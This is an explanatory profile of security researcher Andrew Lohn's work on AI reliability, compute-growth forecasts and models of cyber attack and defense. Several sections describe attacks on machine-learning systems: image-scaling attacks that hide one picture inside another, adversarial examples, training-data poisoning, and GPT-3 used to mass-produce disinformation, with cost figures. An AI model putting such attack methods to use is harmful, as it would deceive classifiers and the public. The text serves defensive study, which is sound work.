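# Andrew Lohn on the limits of computing power and on whether AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

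## Andrew Lohn's career and his work on how AI systems fail

Andrew Lohn is a senior fellow at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. He leads its CyberAI Project, which studies how artificial intelligence will change computer attack and defense. The project also studies the chips, money and algorithms that AI depends on.

According to his biography at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), Lohn earned an engineering degree at McMaster University and a doctorate in electrical engineering at UC Santa Cruz, then worked on materials and nanotechnology at Sandia National Laboratories, NASA, Hewlett Packard Labs and a few startups. He then joined the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, where he worked mainly on cybersecurity and AI. There he and Edward Geist wrote *How Might Artificial Intelligence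 Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), for which they held workshops asking nuclear and AI specialists to think ahead to 2040. Their main finding was that AI could weaken deterrence without controlling a weapon. A country that believes an adversary's AI can locate its hidden missiles has less reason to trust that the missiles would survive a first strike.

In 2023 and 2024 Lohn was Director for Emerging Technology on the National Security Council staff at the White House. According to CSET, he held the post under an Interdepartmental Personnel Act agreement, which lets the federal government borrow staff from universities and similar institutions. His public biographies do not describe the policies he worked on. Afterwards he was a visiting scientist at MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of computing.

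Four terms from computer security recur in his work. A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. The Heartbleed bug, for example, was a vulnerability in OpenSSL, a free encryption program maintained by a handful of volunteers. When the bug became public in April 2014, at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites had it (Lohn, 2021, *Poison in the Well*). An *exploit* is a program or technique that makes use of a vulnerability. For Heartbleed, a one-line command could pull private data out of a server. A *patch* is a software change that removes the vulnerability. The *offense-defense balance* is how far technology and circumstances favor attacking over defending, by some stated measure such as cost or damage.

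In his later arguments about AI in cyber conflict, Lohn assumes that AI components make many mistakes and that an attacker can induce more. He gathered the evidence for this in a series of papers beginning in 2020.

### Error rates and safety standards

In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), Lohn wrote that he thought AI was worse than its reputation on data like its training data and better than its reputation on data just outside it. A common complaint at the time was that AI was brittle, meaning that it was excellent on the first kind of data and useless on the second.

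The first point depends on how industries certify dangerous equipment. They assign each function of a machine a safety integrity level, roughly a tolerable failure rate that gets stricter as the consequences get worse. Carmakers derive the level from the severity of the possible injury, the likelihood of the situation and the driver's chance of controlling it. An airbag that fires for no reason belongs to the strictest automotive class, which allows about one failure in 100 million hours, while the loss of both rear lights belongs to the loosest, which allows about one in a million. Aviation standards range from one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk systems to one in a billion for critical ones.

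Image classifiers fall far short of those standards. The best classifiers of 2020 gave the right label as their first answer for somewhat under 90 percent of the photographs in ImageNet, the standard test collection, and had it among their first five answers in the high nineties. By the more lenient five-answer measure, a classifier might have an error rate of 2 percent. If a camera sent it ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, it would make about 720 mistakes an hour. The low-risk aviation standard of one failure in a thousand hours would allow one mistake in 36 million images. That requires an accuracy of 0.99999997, the figure Lohn gives, and the classifier's error rate is around 700,000 times too high. The loosest automotive level is a thousand times stricter than the aviation standard.

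This comparison is crude because it counts every wrong label as a failure of the whole machine. A car's software can disregard one odd frame if the frames around it agree, though whatever confused the classifier in one frame will often confuse it in the next. Lohn allows for some of this. He notes that integrity levels apply to functions, not single parts, and that engineers can build a function of the strictest automotive class from two independent components of an intermediate class. He also concedes that some standards do not quantify software failure at all. But redundancy has to make up a very large gap here, and Lohn concluded that AI faced a reliability problem before it faced a testing problem.

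To address the second half of the complaint, he took a thousand random ImageNet pictures and degraded them in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches that covered part of the scene, each at ten strengths. He then tested five standard neural networks on the degraded pictures without retraining them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, although the pattern of decline varied. Many small scattered patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced every network's accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area. VGG-16 and VGG-19, two networks from the same family, performed comparatively well when he changed the brightness, while Inception performed badly on that test despite handling noise well.

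Lohn found a similar pattern in published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system. On one set of clearly read newspaper sentences, it got 3.1 percent of words wrong, compared with 5.0 percent for human transcribers. On real recordings with background noise, its error rate rose to 21.6 percent, while the human rate rose only to 11.8 percent.

His weakest claim in the paper is that the decline in image recognition is "not so starkly different from humans". He did not test people on the degraded pictures, and in the one comparison he cites, people outperformed the networks on most kinds of damage. His practical advice does not depend on this claim. He says testers have to estimate how often and how far real conditions will depart from the training data, then measure performance under conditions that different. Software that only detects an unfamiliar input is of limited help when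 nobody can take over, as in a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger.

### Pictures that change when software resizes them

Lohn's next paper dealt with a flaw that an attacker could exploit on purpose, unlike snow, which occurs naturally. The flaw was entirely outside the neural network.

Image classifiers accept pictures of one fixed size. InceptionV3, one of the most popular, takes 299 by 299 pixels, so other software must first shrink the camera's pictures. A common method, bilinear interpolation, uses only some of the original pixels. To reduce a row of N pixels to I pixels, the software matches the i-th new pixel to position (i − 0.5) × N/I in the original row. It does the same for the columns, then blends the four original pixels around the resulting point. When a picture of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels shrinks to 299 by 299, the sampled points lie almost seven pixels apart,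 and about 91 percent of the original has no effect on the result.

An attacker who knows the target size can work out which pixels affect the downscaled image and overwrite them, four at a time, with the pixels of a different picture. A person looking at the full-size file sees the original with a faint, regular speckle, but the classifier receives the other picture. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) first described the attack in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*. Lohn (2020) measured it and tested a remedy in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, which gives the example of a sloth that becomes a shark when the image is downscaled.

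For the measurement he paired up a thousand ImageNet pictures so that each served once as the visible picture and once as the hidden one. The defense was antialiasing, a setting that makes the software average over many neighboring pixels and not just four, so that a few planted ones carry little weight. These are the shares of pictures that InceptionV3 labeled correctly with its first answer:

| Pictures | Resizing | Visible picture | Hidden picture |
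|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Default | 86.9% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | Default | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Unaltered | Antialiasing on | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| Attacked | Antialiasing on | 82.1% | 0.3% |

The hidden picture almost completely replaced the visible one, and antialiasing reversed nearly all of that effect. Antialiasing lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about two percentage points, and it could be orders of magnitude slower for large files. The attack is also specific to one image size. VGG-16, which takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, never gave the hidden picture as its first answer, though stray pixels from it cut the network's accuracy on the visible picture from 71 to 34 percent. Someone who suspects an attack can find the repeating pattern by zooming in or by converting the image to its frequencies, where the pattern is easy to see.

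So one default setting in TensorFlow and OpenCV, two of the most widely used software libraries, allowed a complete takeover of the classifier. Improving the neural network would not have prevented it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) states more generally that the attack works regardless of the training data or the model. It also covers subtler attacks that blend in only part of a second image, or a small trigger, whereas Lohn tested full replacement.

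### Adversarial examples and poisoned data

Most attacks on AI aim at the model itself. Lohn surveyed them for government readers in *Hacking AI* (2020). An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make an AI system misread it. To show how little effort it takes to make one, he started with a photograph of Georgetown University's Healy Hall, which a common classifier labeled a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. His program slightly changed many pixels, each in the direction that raised the score for a label he chose. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but the classifier labeled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The program had at most 20 lines, took about a second and ran on a free online service.

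*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker doesn't always need to break in to do this. Lohn imagines an antivirus program that keeps learning from the files it encounters. An attacker first distributes harmless code that resembles his malware. Once the program has learned to classify such code as safe, he releases the malware.

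*Poison in the Well*, published the following June, explains why poisoning could spread. Almost all AI developers download public datasets, models that others have trained, or libraries of ready-made code instead of building from scratch. When Google moved its translation service to neural networks, the program shrank from 500,000 lines of code to 500, but those 500 relied on TensorFlow, a library with 2.5 million lines. Lohn found that such libraries often did not check whether a downloaded file was genuine, or checked it with a method that cryptographers had broken 15 years earlier. TensorFlow's own security page listed two vulnerabilities for 2019 and 34 for 2020, though the increase may be due as much to harder searching as to worse code. In one experiment he cites, researchers made nearly invisible changes to pictures of frogs and left every label correct, and a model trained on them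 mistook airplanes for frogs. He proposed a government-backed repository of known-good data, models and libraries. In May 2022 he testified before two subcommittees of the House Science Committee on the security of open-source software, which anyone may use and alter.

In 2021 most of this evidence came from laboratories and from attacks on ordinary software. In a memorandum, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, INSS (2026), cites manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public image collection, as evidence that small changes to popular sources can enter training data on a large scale. It also describes the Pravda network, a group of Russian-linked outlets whose material reached several language editions of Wikipedia, from which AI developers may collect it. This method is cruder than poisoning training data with altered frog images, and it doesn't require breaking into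 any system.

The Healy Hall test strongly favored the attacker, because Lohn had an exact copy of the model and fed it the image file directly, with no camera in between. He writes that without the copy, the doctored picture would probably still confuse other classifiers, but it would be harder to make them answer "triceratops". A test like this shows that a weakness exists and that exploiting it takes few resources, but not whether someone attacking a system in actual use could get hold of the model or deliver the input, or whether anything harmful would follow.

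Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent made a Tesla swerve by putting small stickers on the road. But *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, a 2022 paper that Lohn wrote with former RAND colleagues, tested printed patterns against software that finds objects in aerial pictures and found the attack far more difficult than earlier work had suggested. Laboratory tests can also make a model look safer than it is, because they include only known attacks.

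Lohn's answer was to assume the model could fail and design the rest of the system to stay safe. A sticker that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign causes a crash only if the car relies on the sign alone. A car that also measures crossing traffic with a laser, and has a rule against entering blind intersections at speed, will stop anyway. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes the same argument and finds that surveys of the field generally omit the design of the larger system. The argument is a good one for cars, but it is weaker where the AI's output is the only thing anyone checks, as with a filter that screens millions of posts.

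### Why flaws in AI are hard to patch

When a model labels Healy Hall a triceratops, the error comes from the combined effect of millions of numbers, set by the same training that produced the model's correct answers. The developer therefore can't fix it by correcting a faulty line, as a programmer usually can with an ordinary bug. The developer can retrain the model with adversarial examples included, but Lohn points out that retraining takes more resources than finding a new attack, and that a defense against one kind of alteration often fails against a slightly different one. A model that resists attacks that limit the average change per pixel may still fail against attacks that limit the largest change. Defenses can also conflict. Freezing a model prevents further poisoning but also stops it from adapting to new adversarial examples. Lohn compares the problem to hardware flaws, which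 engineers often have to live with, and in 2020 he judged that attackers had the advantage over defenders for the time being.

This calls into question a custom that software security relies on. Researchers who discover a vulnerability normally tell the maker, wait for a patch, and then publish their findings. In a 2022 brief, Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman considered how well that custom suits machine learning. They started from the dilemma, as CSET summarizes it, that information about a flaw helps defenders protect their systems but also helps attackers exploit them. With ordinary software, the patch makes publication more useful to defenders than to attackers. Without a good patch, publication helps defenders less and attackers just as much, though users at least learn not to trust the model with anything important.

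It is also unclear how laws against computer intrusion apply to someone who holds a doctored picture in front of a camera, since that person has not broken into a computer. Lohn helped organize a workshop on such questions, and Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported on it in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*. The authors, who include lawyers as well as security researchers, mainly asked how much AI vulnerabilities differ from those that existing procedures already handle.

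### GPT-3 as a writer of propaganda

In one study, Lohn looked at AI as the attacker's tool rather than the target. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was the first widely known program that could continue almost any text in fluent prose. Lohn, Ben Buchanan, Micah Musser and Katerina Sedova got access to it before the public did and tested whether it could do the work of a disinformation campaign. CSET published the study as *Truth, Lies and Automation* in 2021. It is now a historical document because far stronger models are in everyday use.

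The team tested GPT-3 on six tasks. It did best at producing many short variations on a theme, such as tweets denying climate change, with hardly any human help. It easily imitated the cryptic posts of the QAnon conspiracy theory, and it rewrote news articles with a new slant reasonably well. With a person choosing among its drafts, it wrote messages aimed at particular racial and religious groups within minutes. It did worse on longer pieces. When the researchers supplied headlines from three newspapers and asked for articles to match, only 52 percent of the New York Times imitations had the right style, according to an interview with Lohn on CSET's website. CSET measured style with a classifier it had built itself, so the figure is rough.

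The sixth task was persuasion, which the team tested with a survey. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that 1,171 Americans gave their opinions on political questions and then read short statements by GPT-3 for or against each position. They found the statements at least somewhat convincing 63 percent of the time, and 70 percent when the statement matched what they already thought. Most strikingly, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled after people read five short messages.

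The survey's design limits what that result shows. Humans had selected the messages, so the result belongs to a person and machine working together, and respondents answered right after reading, with no opponent arguing back. The survey also didn't compare the messages with propaganda written by humans. In a later experiment that made this comparison, Americans found GPT-3's articles nearly as compelling as real articles from covert foreign campaigns (Stanford HAI, 2024). Persuasion may still be harder outside a survey. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* notes that much of the research on AI persuasion takes place without the partisan hostility of real political argument, and some evidence suggests that people are harder to persuade amid conflict.

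In *Disinformation at Scale*, presented at the Black Hat security conference that summer, Lohn and Musser (2021) calculated what a disinformation campaign would cost. Running GPT-3 took about $50 an hour in rented processors, and a message of 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) took a second and a half, so each message cost about two cents. To produce 1 percent of a flow of 850 million messages a day, a government would need 150 copies of the model running around the clock, at $65 million a year. It would also need about 350,000 accounts, each posting once an hour. A state could easily find the money, but hiding that many accounts would be much harder. Lohn and Musser, who saw little hope of recognizing machine-written text by reading it, advised defenders to look for the accounts.

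## The forecast that growth in computing power would slow

*Disinformation at Scale* estimated the cost of running a trained model. A few months later, the same two researchers, Lohn and Musser (2022), examined in *AI and Compute* how long developers could afford to keep training bigger ones. They concluded that the growth in computing power behind the previous decade of AI progress could last a few more years at most, and might already be slowing.

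*Training compute* is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Researchers often measure it in *petaFLOPS-days*. One petaFLOPS-day is a thousand trillion calculations per second for one day, or about 8.64 × 10^19 calculations. An ordinary laptop would need about a year to do that many. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used to train the most demanding models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, the year of AlexNet, an image classifier that made deep learning popular. This *compute trendline* rises about 11.5-fold a year, far faster than Moore's law, under which the power of a single chip doubles about every two years. Lohn and Musser extended the trendline to see when it would hit a limit.

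### The cost of staying on the trendline

They first estimated cost. A rented Google TPU v3, a processor built for AI, would take about 57 hours and cost about $450 to complete one petaFLOPS-day at its advertised top speed. At that price, GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million to train. Real systems never run at top speed, and they thought $4.6 million was more realistic, but they used the lower price to avoid exaggerating the predicted slowdown.

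The trendline was at 20,000 petaFLOPS-days when GPT-3 came out in 2020 and at just over a million by the end of 2021. A model on the trendline at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. At 11.5-fold growth a year, the cost of one model would reach $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory, in October 2022. It would reach the $13.25 billion cost of finding the Higgs boson in May 2023 and exceed the gross domestic product of the United States in June 2026. Because nobody would pay that much, the authors expected growth to fall below the trendline within two or three years.

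Cheaper chips hardly change the result. On the trendline, the computing used by the largest model doubles seven times in two years. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles once in that time, the model's cost still doubles six times, rising about 64-fold. This only delays the date when the cost passes GDP to May 2027. If computing per dollar doubles every four years, which was closer to the recent record, the date is November 2026.

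Chips have since improved faster than either assumption. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of figures from a nonprofit that tracks the resources behind AI, puts the growth in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. But by the forecast's calculations, even a doubling every year would have delayed the crossing only to the end of the decade.

### Chip supply and the difficulty of splitting a model

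Even with enough money, developers can't buy more chips than manufacturers make. Lohn and Musser based their estimate of the supply on the 123 million graphics processors (GPUs) shipped in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia made about 15 percent of them, a rate of 75 million a year. Data centers brought in 37 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that data centers also took 37 percent of its chips. After allowing for other makers, they estimated a supply of 35 million AI processors a year. If a processor lasts three years, then by December 2025 a single model on the trendline would need every AI processor in every data center, running continuously for all three years.

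The weak step is treating 37 percent of revenue as 37 percent of units. Data center chips cost much more than gaming chips, so their share of units is far smaller, as noted in a footnote in the paper. For comparison, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, after a 65 percent rise in three months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The figure of 35 million a year for 2021 was probably many times too high. The overestimate lets the trendline continue for longer, but the effect is small because the line is so steep that a tenfold error in the limit moves the date by only about a year.

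The remaining limit was the engineering problem of splitting a model across many processors. Developers used to give each processor a full copy of the model and its own slice of the training data, but the largest models no longer fit on one processor. Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model announced in October 2021, had 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers used 4,480 GPUs and spread each copy of the model over 280 of them. They divided the network's layers among 35 servers, then divided each layer among eight GPUs. These processors must constantly pass results to one another, and at large scale the connections between them become congested. Lohn and Musser called this "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, and noted that some experts doubted whether developers could split networks of GPT-3's type much further.

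Developers did split training across more processors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. That is over 20 times as many as Megatron-Turing used.

### Advice to spend on people

If compute could not keep growing at the old rate, researchers would have to use it more efficiently. But between 2012 and 2018, better algorithms cut the computing needed to match AlexNet by a factor of only 25, while the training compute of the largest models rose 300,000-fold. Lohn and Musser still expected progress to continue, through more efficient methods and models built for one job. Their example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training took a few weeks on 16 TPUs and probably cost tens of thousands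 of dollars.

They therefore advised the US government to invest in talented people rather than try to outspend rivals on computing. It should pay for more computer science education and issue more H-1B work visas to AI researchers. The National AI Research Resource, a planned federal program to support academics, should lend them processors and also teach them to design efficient algorithms and manage large clusters. They also wanted the owners of the largest models to let vetted outside researchers use them, where security allowed, so that people with small or moderate budgets could still contribute.

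Whether or not the forecast is right, the advice about access holds for as long as a leading model costs more to train than a university can pay. The same costs affect who can afford AI for attack or defense. The preference for talent over spending depends more on the forecast, because it assumes that extra computing power will produce less progress than it used to.

### Diminishing returns

Lohn (2023) argued for that assumption directly in *Scaling AI*. The paper examined whether developers would want to continue, while the 2022 report had examined when they would be unable to.

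Researchers had found that many measures of a model's performance follow a power law, meaning they improve in proportion to training compute raised to a fixed exponent. OpenAI had published such a curve for programming problems, and Lohn converted it to dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. By this estimate, a $10 million model would write a working program 64 percent of the time, a $100 million model 74 percent, a $1 billion model about 80 percent, and a $1 trillion model just over 91 percent. Someone had adapted GPT-4 to score 94.4 percent on the same kind of problem without training a larger model. Reaching that score by scaling alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

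These figures make scaling look somewhat worse than it is. No success rate can pass 100 percent, so the curve has to flatten however good the model becomes. Small gains also compound on a task where every step has to be right. In Lohn's example of multiplication, a model that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time gets a whole ten-digit answer right only about 35 percent of the time, but at 99 percent per digit it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. He accepted that a modest improvement might make something valuable or dangerous possible, and proposed breaking complex tasks into parts to find out where that would happen.

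Larger models also cost more to use. The best-known rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data makes the number of parameters grow with about the square root of the budget. The cost of each answer depends mainly on the number of parameters, since the chip has to load them from memory. Spending 100 times more on training therefore makes a model about ten times more expensive to run. Lohn estimated the cost of running a $100 million model at 24 cents per thousand tokens, when OpenAI was charging 12. He thought smaller designs and less precise arithmetic could cut this to about 4 cents.

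He also saw signs of weak demand for the largest models. In July 2023 the two most popular language models on Hugging Face, the main site for publicly available models, had 110 million and 561 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the largest. Each got more than 40 million downloads a month. People downloaded the smallest model in Meta's first LLaMA family 25 times as often as the largest. Lohn acknowledged that download counts were biased, because companies kept the most capable models on their own servers and rented them out. Nobody could download those models, so the counts left out the customers most likely to want large ones. Later, in May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

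### The slowdown in Epoch's data

*Scaling AI* also tests the forecast statistically. Lohn took the models in Epoch's database that had used at least a tenth as much compute as the previous record holder. He compared how well a straight line on a logarithmic scale and a line with one bend described their growth. The bent line, which rises more slowly after the bend, fit the data much better. By one standard criterion, the odds against the straight line were 50 million to one. He also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which were about 250, 500 and 1,000 days.

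Epoch AI replied in 2024 with an analysis that used three times as much data as its previous one. It defined the frontier differently, as the ten models with the most training compute at any time, and also found that growth had slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. The rate depends on whether the data include two Go-playing programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used enormous amounts of compute to simulate games. With them included, growth looks faster before 2018 and slower afterwards, at 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI drew its trendline through the same early years, which may partly explain why it was so steep.

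Lohn and Epoch AI agree that growth slowed, but differ on the cause and on what to expect next. Lohn thought diminishing returns were probably making companies reluctant to spend. Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that early deep learning used little computing power compared with what existing hardware could supply, so developers could scale up quickly until they needed large, purpose-built clusters. On this account, the catching-up period ended in 2018, and the best guess for the near future was steady growth of 4- to 5-fold a year. The timing favors Epoch's explanation, because growth slowed years before a training run cost $100 million and before the chip shortage of 2021.

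### Whether the trendline broke

Growth did slow, by a wide margin. Developers now treat training compute as a trade secret, so the recent figures are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 calculations, and a summary of Epoch AI's findings names xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26. The New York Times has since put GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The table compares these estimates with the trendline, extended at the same 3.4-month doubling time.

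| Date | Trendline (calculations) | Actual model | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 1.7 × 10^24 | GPT-3, 3.1 × 10^23 | about 5-fold |
| March 2023 | 1.7 × 10^27 | GPT-4, 2 × 10^25 | about 85-fold |
| July 2025 | 5 × 10^29 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | about 1,000-fold |
| October 2026 | 1.2 × 10^31 | GPT-6 Astra, nearly 10^27 | over 10,000-fold |

Even an unknown larger run would not reach the line. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, puts the largest models of 2026 at 1.3 × 10^27, which is thousands of times too small.

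The first row shows that the break from the trendline was partly an observation, since GPT-3 was already below the line in 2020. Lohn and Musser also noted that a trillion-parameter model then under discussion would have been about a year behind it. They were right that the slowdown might have started, but growth remained very rapid. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trendline's annual increase is 11.5-fold, more than twice as large, and the difference compounds each year.

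Their projection for GPT-4 came much closer than the trendline. They defined GPT-4 in advance as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters. Using OpenAI's equations for efficient training, they calculated that it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.9 × 10^25 calculations, and cost about $200 million. The compute figure is about twice Epoch AI's later estimate, and the cost is twice the $100 million that OpenAI said it had spent.

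Some of this was luck, because the projection assumed too large a model and too little training data, and the two errors largely offset each other. After the 2022 report came out, developers learned that a smaller model trained on more data gives better results for the same money. In 2023 Lohn estimated that $100 million would buy a model of roughly 370 to 520 billion parameters, far below 17.5 trillion. Unlike the trendline, the projection still gave a realistic idea of what a major developer would spend on its next model.

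### Whether progress turned away from scale

Lohn and Musser expected a "partial re-orientation" from more compute to other approaches. Testing this forecast requires separating two kinds of spending, one of which is the cost of a single training run. In 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put this cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for the most advanced models, counting only the share of the cluster's cost that falls within the training period. Lohn and Musser had doubted that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson, and by these figures nobody had come close to doing so.

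The other is a company's whole compute bill, which also covers experiments, smaller models and answering customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, three-quarters of what it cost to find the Higgs boson. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. Spending at these companies shows that they had not turned away from compute. Anthropic's was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold, and OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

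Developers have also continued to credit compute for their results. In October 2026, Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organizational investment, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Epoch AI writes that scale is the dominant factor in AI progress.

Better methods also mattered a great deal. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies putting large amounts of compute into experiments to find better training recipes before committing to an expensive run. It also reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller rivals, despite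 a record amount of training data. This supports the argument in *Scaling AI* that ingenuity can beat size. But both the experiments and long chains of reasoning require compute. Researchers found better methods by using more of it, whereas the 2022 report forecast that better methods would make up for a shortage.

### What an extrapolation can establish

The 2022 forecast compares an exponential trend with a ceiling, such as national income or the supply of chips. If the trend is steep enough, it must reach any plausible ceiling soon, and even large mistakes about the ceiling barely change the date. This is why the authors could be confident with such rough numbers. The calculation does not predict the growth rate after the trend breaks. Compute could have leveled off in 2022 or grown 5-fold a year, and either would have been consistent with it.

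Past data would not have been enough to determine the growth rate either. Epoch AI showed that growth of 4- to 5-fold a year from GPT-3 onward almost exactly matches the computing power used to train GPT-4, but it chose that range after seeing data on later models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have had to consider rates from 3-fold to 7-fold a year. After five years, the highest of those rates yields almost 70 times as much computing power as the lowest.

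Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, the cost of a run that was $500 million in 2025 would pass US GDP in the mid-2030s, so this trend must end as well. The supply of chips may end it sooner. The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, while that of the largest training runs is growing 5-fold, so each year those runs need twice the share of new supply. That share has some room to grow, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Yet spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that a large acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes. Developers have also been training for longer each year, but Epoch AI expects runs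 to reach their longest worthwhile length, about nine months, around 2027.

In April 2025 Lohn was still writing about computing and financing constraints on AI. The evidence on financing is mixed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a 2026 case study of Anthropic, which finds that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. It also includes an analysis showing that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest more than they take in by the end of 2026.

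## Mathematical models of patching and layered defenses

Lohn forecast computing power by extending a measured trend, but he used mathematical models to study the contest between hackers and defenders. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), he and Krystal Jackson, then a visiting junior fellow at CSET, took equations that describe how attacks and repairs go today and changed the inputs to represent better AI. They wanted people who disagree about AI to put their assumptions into numbers that others could dispute, and did not expect precise predictions. The equations are in a technical companion, also titled *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022).

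### Phishing and the search for vulnerabilities

Their first example is phishing, in which an attacker sends messages to trick someone into giving access to an organization's network. The attacker needs one person to click before anyone reports a message. If each recipient clicks with probability c, and each message sets off an alarm with probability a, the chance that N messages succeed undetected is [1 − (1 − c)^N] × (1 − a)^N. Sending more messages raises the first factor and lowers the second, so the attacker's chance of success is highest at some particular number of messages.

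For ordinary phishing, Lohn and Jackson assumed that 3 percent of recipients click, 1.5 percent report the message, and software flags 1 percent of messages. The attacker then does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28 percent chance of getting in unnoticed. For AI that tailors each message to its reader, they raised the click rate to 30 percent. The best number of messages falls to nine, and the chance of success rises to 84 percent. The 84 percent figure assumes that only 0.5 percent of recipients report the message, as in the companion. The main report's table lists 1.5 percent, which would give about 77 percent. If detection software also improves and flags 25 percent of messages, the best number falls to two and the chance of success returns to 28 percent.

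Lohn and Jackson concluded that, despite the tripled success rate, AI would change little for organizations that attackers already target, because a person can write nine good messages by hand and skilled attackers already do. They expected more trouble for organizations that attackers had not thought worth the effort, since GPT-3 wrote their sample email for less than half a cent. The model assumes that one reported message lets defenders find all the others. If an AI varied the sender and the links as well as the wording, defenders might find far fewer of the others from one report, and sending more messages would carry less risk.

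The second example is the search for vulnerabilities, where the number found per week tends to fall as a power of time, C × t^(−α). C is the initial rate and α measures how quickly the rate falls. Lohn and Jackson compared people hunting bugs for payment with simple fuzzing, in which a program feeds software altered inputs until something crashes. From published data they estimated C at about 85 and α at 3 for the fuzzer, and 6 and 0.4 for the people. The fuzzer finds far more at first, but by these figures, after a year it would find less than one vulnerability in a thousand weeks, while the people would still be finding more than one a week.

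When α is above one, the total number of discoveries has a limit, and a faster search reaches it sooner, perhaps before the software goes on sale. When α is below one, the total keeps growing as long as the search continues. Lohn and Jackson therefore welcomed AI that searches faster but worried that AI that searches more creatively would keep finding flaws in software already in use. As they acknowledge, real programs contain a finite number of flaws, so the danger depends on how long it would take to find them all. It also depends on what happens after each discovery, which their third model covers.

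### Why installing patches matters more than writing them

Once a vulnerability becomes public, defenders have to write a patch and install it everywhere, while attackers have to write an exploit. For Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used piece of free software, installing the patch took much longer than writing it. A researcher told the software's maintainers about the flaw on November 24, 2021, and they had a patch ready when they announced it on December 9. Four months later there were still vulnerable systems all over the internet.

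Lohn and Jackson fitted curves to past data on how long it takes to develop a patch, install it, and develop an exploit. Developers finish about 78 percent of patches before the vulnerability becomes public. The model covers only the other 22 percent, and the fitted curve shows half of those ready within about ten days. *Patch adoption*, the installation of a released patch on the systems that need it, takes much longer. About half of systems still lack the patch 100 days after its release. About half of vulnerabilities have an exploit within 50 days. The model adds the two patching delays to get the share of systems still unpatched on a given day, then multiplies that share by the probability that an exploit exists. The result is the share of systems that an attacker could break into through a typical vulnerability. It peaks at 41 percent on day 55 and is still 8.5 percent after a year.

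The equations give these shares for day 100:

| Change | Systems exposed on day 100 |
|---|---|
| None | about 37% |
| Patches written instantly | about 31% |
| Patches installed five times faster | about 10% |
| Exploits written instantly | about 60% |
| Exploits and patches both written instantly | about 50% |
| Exploits written instantly, patches installed five times faster | about 15% |

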